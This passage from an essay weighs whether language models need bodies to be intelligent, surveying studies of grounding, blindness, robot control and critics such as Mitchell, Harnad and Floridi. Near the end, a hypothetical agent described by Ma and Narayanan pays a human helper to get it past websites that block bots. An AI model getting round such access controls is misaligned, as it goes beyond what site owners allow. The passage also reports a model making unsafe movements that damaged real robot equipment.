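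A few thousand ratings can't supply the smell or feel of things named by other words, so GPT-4o-mini must already have had much of that information. Some of the gain probably came from practice at rating, because training on multiple-choice questions about the senses helped much less. GPT-4o-mini had also learned from images, so it is weaker evidence than the Chinese embeddings about what text carries. Both studies also needed ratings from people with bodies to extract the information.

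Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave descriptions to LLaMA3-70B, a text-only model, and had it supply the word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Given 24 worked examples, it got 89% right. The similarities between its internal representations of concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with people's similarity ratings. They also predicted which of three pictured objects people would choose as the odd one out 52% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Among 66 other open models, the better ones tended to arrange concepts in much the same way.

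This fits the poor ratings of movement. A model can learn from text that a cup is more like a mug than a spoon without learning how any of them feels in the hand. Because text carries some information about physical objects, researchers can't treat language and bodily experience as two separate sources of knowledge. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) raise this difficulty in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, their commentary on the study of 4,442 words.

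### What people born blind know

Studies of people born blind help test whether someone can learn a concept without the relevant sense. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind or partially sighted understood colour concepts much as sighted people do. Yang and colleagues report that people born blind can also learn about shape, texture and size from descriptions and by inference. But they also describe a 2019 experiment by Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny in which blind adults had much more trouble than sighted adults sorting animals by colour.

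These results are compatible if someone can know how colours relate to one another without knowing what colour particular animals are. Blindness would then leave gaps in a person's knowledge of colour without removing the concept. Such gaps don't make blind people less intelligent, so similar gaps in an LLM are poor evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

Unlike a text-only model, which has no senses, a blind person can stroke a cat, hear it and pick it up, and use all of that to make sense of what other people say about its appearance. The evidence from blindness therefore counts against the view that each concept needs its own sense, but it doesn't show that a mind could do without any senses.

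### Putting a language model in charge of a robot

Ratings and quizzes test only what a model can put into words. Several groups have now let models control robots, which tests whether they can use what they have learned. The models in these experiments all take images as input, so the results are about learning without a body rather than from text alone. In an early example, *Embodied GPT-5.1* (Spinelli and Martins, 2026), GPT-5.1 steered a small wheeled robot towards a toy penguin. The robot touched the penguin in four of five trials and knocked it over in two of five.

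Newer models can operate robot arms. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) put nine models in control of a real two-armed robot, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. At each step, the model received pictures from three cameras and chose where each gripper should go, which way it should point and how wide it should open. Ordinary software calculated the joint angles. The model had 40 moves to complete a task such as stacking bowls or putting the cap on a pen, with partial credit for each stage. The best models had average scores of 45% to 48%, based on grading by GPT-6 Astra, which assessed the videos, including its own.

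The models usually identified the right next step. All of them worked out that the bowls were too wide for the gripper and had to be pinched by the side. But the bowls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held one or had closed on nothing. The only reliable check was to try lifting. The five stronger models did this consistently and stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials. The four weaker ones often wasted moves by trying to grasp a bowl they already held, and succeeded in at most 25% of trials. Even the stronger models made mistakes of touch and force. For example, Opus 5.5 squeezed a pen lid on its curved surface and shot it out of reach.

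Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, found a similar gap in simulation. Four leading models scored 86% to 99% on following instructions and 69% to 83% on spatial reasoning, but only 39% to 47% on handling objects. The best controllers trained specially for robots scored 63% to 66% on handling objects.

However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* that GPT-6 Astra completed 22% of trials on another simulated benchmark, more than any of 40 specially trained controllers. GPT-5.5 completed under 1%. Astra did well on tasks that depended on understanding an instruction and badly on those that depended on precision or timing. When the researchers moved it to real robot arms, they had to stop because it kept making unsafe movements and damaged the equipment.

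These results are evidence against a strong form of the developmental claim, namely that a system that has never had a body can't handle objects at all. Outsiders don't know everything the companies trained these models on, though, and it may have included data from robots. The failures with contact and force would be expected if people rarely write about these things, but Zhang and colleagues caution that poor perception or the control software could also be the cause.

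Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score by a model on their tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. If text and images leave out something that only a body can supply, scores should level off well before the models can handle objects reliably.

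## How Mitchell and embodied-cognition theorists answer

In her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell agrees that language, at the scale developers now use, captures "an enormous amount of information" about the physical and social worlds. But she still rejects the competence reply. Language models make errors that people wouldn't make, and she concludes that whatever internal models of the world they have are "not like ours". She and others also argue that language models can succeed without humanlike understanding, that their knowledge comes from people with bodies, and that they have no needs and care about nothing.

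### Errors that people wouldn't make

Mitchell uses "jagged intelligence" to mean great skill at some problems alongside surprising failures at similar ones. Her main example is a school word problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count. Anyone who mistakes the remark about size for a cue to subtract five gets 185.

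The example comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, a study by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple. They added irrelevant clauses like this one to grade-school problems, and the models' accuracy fell by up to 65%. Models still struggled after seeing several solved versions of the same question. The researchers suspect that models copy reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

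The newest models in that study, such as o1-preview, date from 2024, and later results are mixed. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that irrelevant details in Bangla school problems still misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered competition problems in 13 other ways, for example by distorting the syntax. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. None of these three models has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why Claude did so much worse.

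Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked inside Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, for the cause. They found that the model first drops story details such as names, then plans which operations to perform, fills in the numbers and calculates. Irrelevant clauses disrupt the planning stage. They traced the disruption to a small set of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. Some of these heads pushed the model towards the wrong plan, while others pushed against it. When the researchers amplified the second group, the model solved about half of the problems it had failed, without further training. In those cases it already had what it needed to ignore the clause, so a lack of experience with fruit can't explain those failures.

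Errors like these are good evidence that models work differently from people. To show that the lack of a body causes them, Mitchell would need errors concentrated in areas where having a body matters. The models' poor ratings of movement and the robot that squeezed a pen lid out of reach would both support her argument better than the kiwi example.

Jaggedness weakens the competence reply's third premise, that broad competence is at least good evidence of general intelligence. As Mitchell points out, people who are good at one task are often good at similar tasks, but the same isn't true of models. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. If a model's successes predict so little, its scores don't establish that it is generally intelligent, and the necessity and developmental claims have no counterexample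 yet. But this defence works only while models remain jagged. The models' errors also give the explanatory claim some support, because a good theory of human thought should predict the mistakes that humans make.

### Understanding of another kind

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, warn that a model can pass a test of understanding without understanding as people do. BERT scored close to humans on a test of picking which of two statements was consistent with an argument. Other researchers found that words such as "not" often gave away the answer. When they removed these clues, BERT did little better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer think that human understanding depends instead on concepts, including mental models of what causes what. People build these from little data and use them to explain events and imagine how they might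 have gone differently.

They illustrate the case against machine understanding with the word "tickle". People know what it means for a tickle to make them laugh because they have bodies. An LLM can use the word but has never had the sensation. On this view, understanding a tickle means connecting the word to a sensation rather than to other words.

The example is convincing about tickles. Chalmers would accept it, since he thinks a mind without senses couldn't fully grasp pain. But someone who isn't ticklish can still reason well, and a model can learn from text that people can't tickle themselves. The example extends to general intelligence only if most reasoning depends on sensations, which is the point in dispute.

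A 2022 survey asked natural-language processing researchers whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer don't take either side. They suggest that statistical correlations on a huge scale might amount to "a new, nonhuman form of understanding", which they compare with the "alien" intuition of the chess-playing program AlphaZero. They expect LLMs to do best on problems that require vast stored knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is limited but causes are clear. Anyone who accepts that a bodiless machine might understand in this way has little reason to hold the necessity claim. The explanatory claim is unaffected, though, because a machine that understands in a nonhuman way may reveal little about how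 humans understand.

Mitchell has kept to roughly this position since. In a 2025 TLS review of a book by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, she grants that LLMs have captured "something of the semantics of language". They can, for instance, use the surrounding words to tell a bird's bill from a plumber's. But she says they arguably have no sense of self, no motivations and no feelings. She also complains that Summerfield confuses whether any machine could think with whether today's LLMs do, and her own doubts in the review are about today's LLMs.

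In the same review, she discusses the view that LLMs are "cultural technologies", more like libraries than minds. She points out that people don't normally credit the Library of Congress with knowledge, however many books it holds. That is true, but a library has never solved a problem that its books didn't already answer. Mitchell says in The Yale Review that AI systems have helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology.

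Mitchell was most open about her uncertainty in a June 2025 interview with the writer Jessica Nordell, *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI* (Nordell, 2025). She said that in the 1980s it was "unimaginable" that machines could absorb so much from language alone. She called the body "very important" to human intelligence. When Nordell asked about machines, Mitchell turned to morality and said that even "do no harm" depends on context, since a vaccination hurts a child for the child's own good. She wasn't sure how a machine could learn concepts such as harm, fairness and trust without interacting with the world, but said that it might be possible.

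Text-trained models seem more likely to have gaps in their understanding of touch than of moral concepts, because people have written very little about how hard to grip a glass and a great deal about when it is right to hurt someone. A model might understand moral concepts and have no motivation to act on them, but that would not be a failure of understanding.

Mitchell also told Nordell that models train on roughly 5,000 times as many words as a child encounters by age ten. Some researchers think children learn so efficiently because they act on the world, for example by dropping Cheerios from a highchair to see what happens. If so, a body makes learning much more efficient, but the developmental claim requires more than that.

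### Borrowed embodiment

Another answer is that LLMs depend on the bodies of the people who wrote their training text. Stevan Harnad, the psychologist who posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, defends this view in a published dialogue with GPT-4. *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025) starts from the fact that a dictionary defines words only with other words. A reader who knows none of them can look up definitions forever without learning what any word refers to.

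Harnad and his colleagues calculated that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. Someone who had learned the right 1,000 by seeing and handling things could learn the rest from definitions. An LLM has no such starting set, so Harnad concludes that none of its words are grounded. He calls them "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, just as a dictionary's words depend on the grounding of its compilers.

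Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the mappings between them. They compare two ways for a person in some situation *h* to arrive at claims about the world. The person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, which gives a set of claims P_human(h). Or the person can prompt a model and interpret its output, which gives a set P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

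P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

The condition is that every claim in the answer must be one that an ideally well-informed person could have drawn from reliable texts. Air Canada's chatbot broke this condition when it invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. Floridi and colleagues add that people also have direct experience of the world, which models lack. In their view, models therefore avoid the grounding problem without solving it. Models inherit the structure that human grounding gives to text, without being grounded themselves.

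Floridi and colleagues omit experience from the model's side of their diagram, so the mathematics doesn't prove that models lack it. They omit it for philosophical reasons, which they also apply to robots. They argue that a robot's camera images and sensor readings are only more representations. If they are right, giving a machine a body wouldn't ground its symbols either, so the machine must lack something else. Floridi and colleagues point to the richness of human experience and to people's ability to answer for what they say. They also admit that philosophers disagree about whether much better sensing and movement could ground a machine.

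Appealing to borrowed embodiment also means giving up the claim that the machine itself needs a body. If everything LLMs can do depends on the experience of the people who wrote their training text, then only those people needed bodies. A historian of ancient Rome similarly relies on what other people saw. Harnad would reply that the historian has at least seen other cities, whereas the model has no experience of its own. That difference is real, but it limits what the model can do only if ungrounded words cause failures that grounded words would prevent.

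Floridi and colleagues argue that a model will always make some things up, because it can't check statistically plausible claims against the world. But people check most facts by consulting texts, and a model with a search engine can do that too.

Harnad's stricter test requires a machine to match people both in conversation and in what they can do in the physical world. A machine without a body would fail, but only because the test includes bodily skills.

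That leaves the explanatory claim and the historical point, which few people would deny, that today's bodiless models could not exist if embodied people hadn't written so much down.

### Action, needs and concern

In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Browning and the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun argued that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if its training lasted "until the heat death of the universe". They were writing soon after a Google engineer had declared the company's chatbot a person. LeCun is still as critical, and Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart". But the 2022 claim covers only systems trained on language alone, so it doesn't rule out human-like intelligence in a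 model that also learns from video but has no body.

Anthony Chemero, a philosopher and psychologist, thinks bodies matter because living things have to survive. In the University of Cincinnati's *AI not intelligent like its maker* (2023), he says that people care about the world for this reason, whereas LLMs "don't give a damn". He still accepts that AI is intelligent in the everyday sense, and so gives up the necessity claim. *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied* (Chemero, 2023) concludes that LLMs can't replace all theories of cognition and that researchers must study people as embodied, social animals. This is the explanatory claim, which the competence reply doesn't address.

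The psychologist Arthur Glenberg and the cognitive scientist Cameron Jones made a more testable argument in The Conversation about affordances, the uses an object has for a creature with a particular body. For example, people can fan a fire with a paper map because they have hands that can wave it. They argued that a model without a body can't work out affordances for itself and can only appear to do so if its training text included something similar.

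GPT-3's answers seemed to support them. It ranked a stone above a map for fanning coals, a hairpin above a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun above a sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair. But GPT-4 got all three right. Glenberg and Jones suggested that it might have learned from earlier inputs, or benefited from its size or its training on images. They then found a new question that it got wrong, when it answered that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a lightbulb with its bottom cut off.

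The robot experiments of 2026 are a harder test, because a model has to find a use for the object in front of it. All nine models that Leet and colleagues tested worked out how to pick up the bowls. That counts against the claim that a machine can't identify affordances without a body of its own, unless the models had learned how to do this from robot data.

The most ambitious version of this argument concerns the inside of the body. Living bodies regulate their temperature, blood sugar and water, and the resulting signals affect emotion, memory and attention. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, Antonio Damasio and colleagues (2025) call keeping track of one's own state internal embodiment, and interacting with the world external embodiment. They argue that AI researchers have worked almost entirely on the external kind, and that models also need the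 internal kind to generalise as people do.

Their main example of failure is weak support for this. A point-light display shows a person as about a dozen dots on the joints, and people recognise the figure at once. Gemini 2.0 identified one as a constellation. Later versions did much better, though Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when the picture was tilted by 20 degrees. The later models improved without gaining bodily states such as hunger or body temperature, and Kadambi and colleagues expect more training to bring further gains.

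They have better evidence on cooperation. They cite an experiment in which artificial agents helped one another only when the researchers had linked the agents' internal states, so that one agent's condition affected another's. Kadambi and colleagues propose similar tests for language models. A model would have to keep simulated variables such as energy and temperature stable, even when resting or finding "food" interfered with its task.

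If they are right, human-level reasoning can't be separated from needs and feelings, which is Mitchell's integration claim. But a program on an ordinary server could implement their remedy. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports that they don't think AI has to replicate human neurobiology and that they think simulating the regulatory role of internal states would be enough.

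### Can a digital environment replace a body?

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept much of what these critics say about action and goals, but deny that either requires a body. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. An agent counts as intelligent, on their definition, if it has four properties:

- Motivation: it ranks some states of its environment as better than others.
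- Prediction: it can anticipate what comes next. LLMs show that this is possible without grounding.
- Understanding of causes: it learns what its actions change, which requires interaction.
- Learning from experience: it uses past results to reach better states.

Ma and Narayanan argue that a digital environment with consistent rules can supply everything on this list. They imagine a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It explores the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. It sells code fixes, compares its income from each kind of work and does more of what earns the most. They respond to the argument that intelligence comes from the struggle to survive by saying that survival is just a very difficult long-term goal, and that a sufficiently complex digital goal could serve the same purpose. They note that even LeCun has proposed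 that machines could learn about the world in simulations.

The imagined agent still depends on a human body for some tasks, even though the ideas are all its own. A human helper, who only follows instructions, transfers money for it and gets it past websites that block bots.

The definition has bigger problems. A chess program that learns by playing against itself arguably has all four properties, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Ma and Narayanan check the properties against five established definitions, one of which measures intelligence by success "in a wide range of environments", and these would include the physical world. They answer that intelligence means mastery of one's *own* environment, so a digital agent needs no physical intuition. But this makes the agent intelligent by narrowing what it has to master. They also say that a program that doesn't care about anything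 could be intelligent, which rules out Chemero's objection by definition.

Their argument works better against the developmental claim. Mitchell stresses that people learn by intervening in the world, but models already learn by intervening in software.

Ma and Narayanan expect AI to arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated world is hard to build. This concession seems too generous, since models without bodies were writing software and passing Turing tests while robots still had trouble holding objects. Ma and Narayanan also concede that having a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. The robots' trouble with contact and force supports this second concession better, though the robots' scores were still rising quickly in October 2026.
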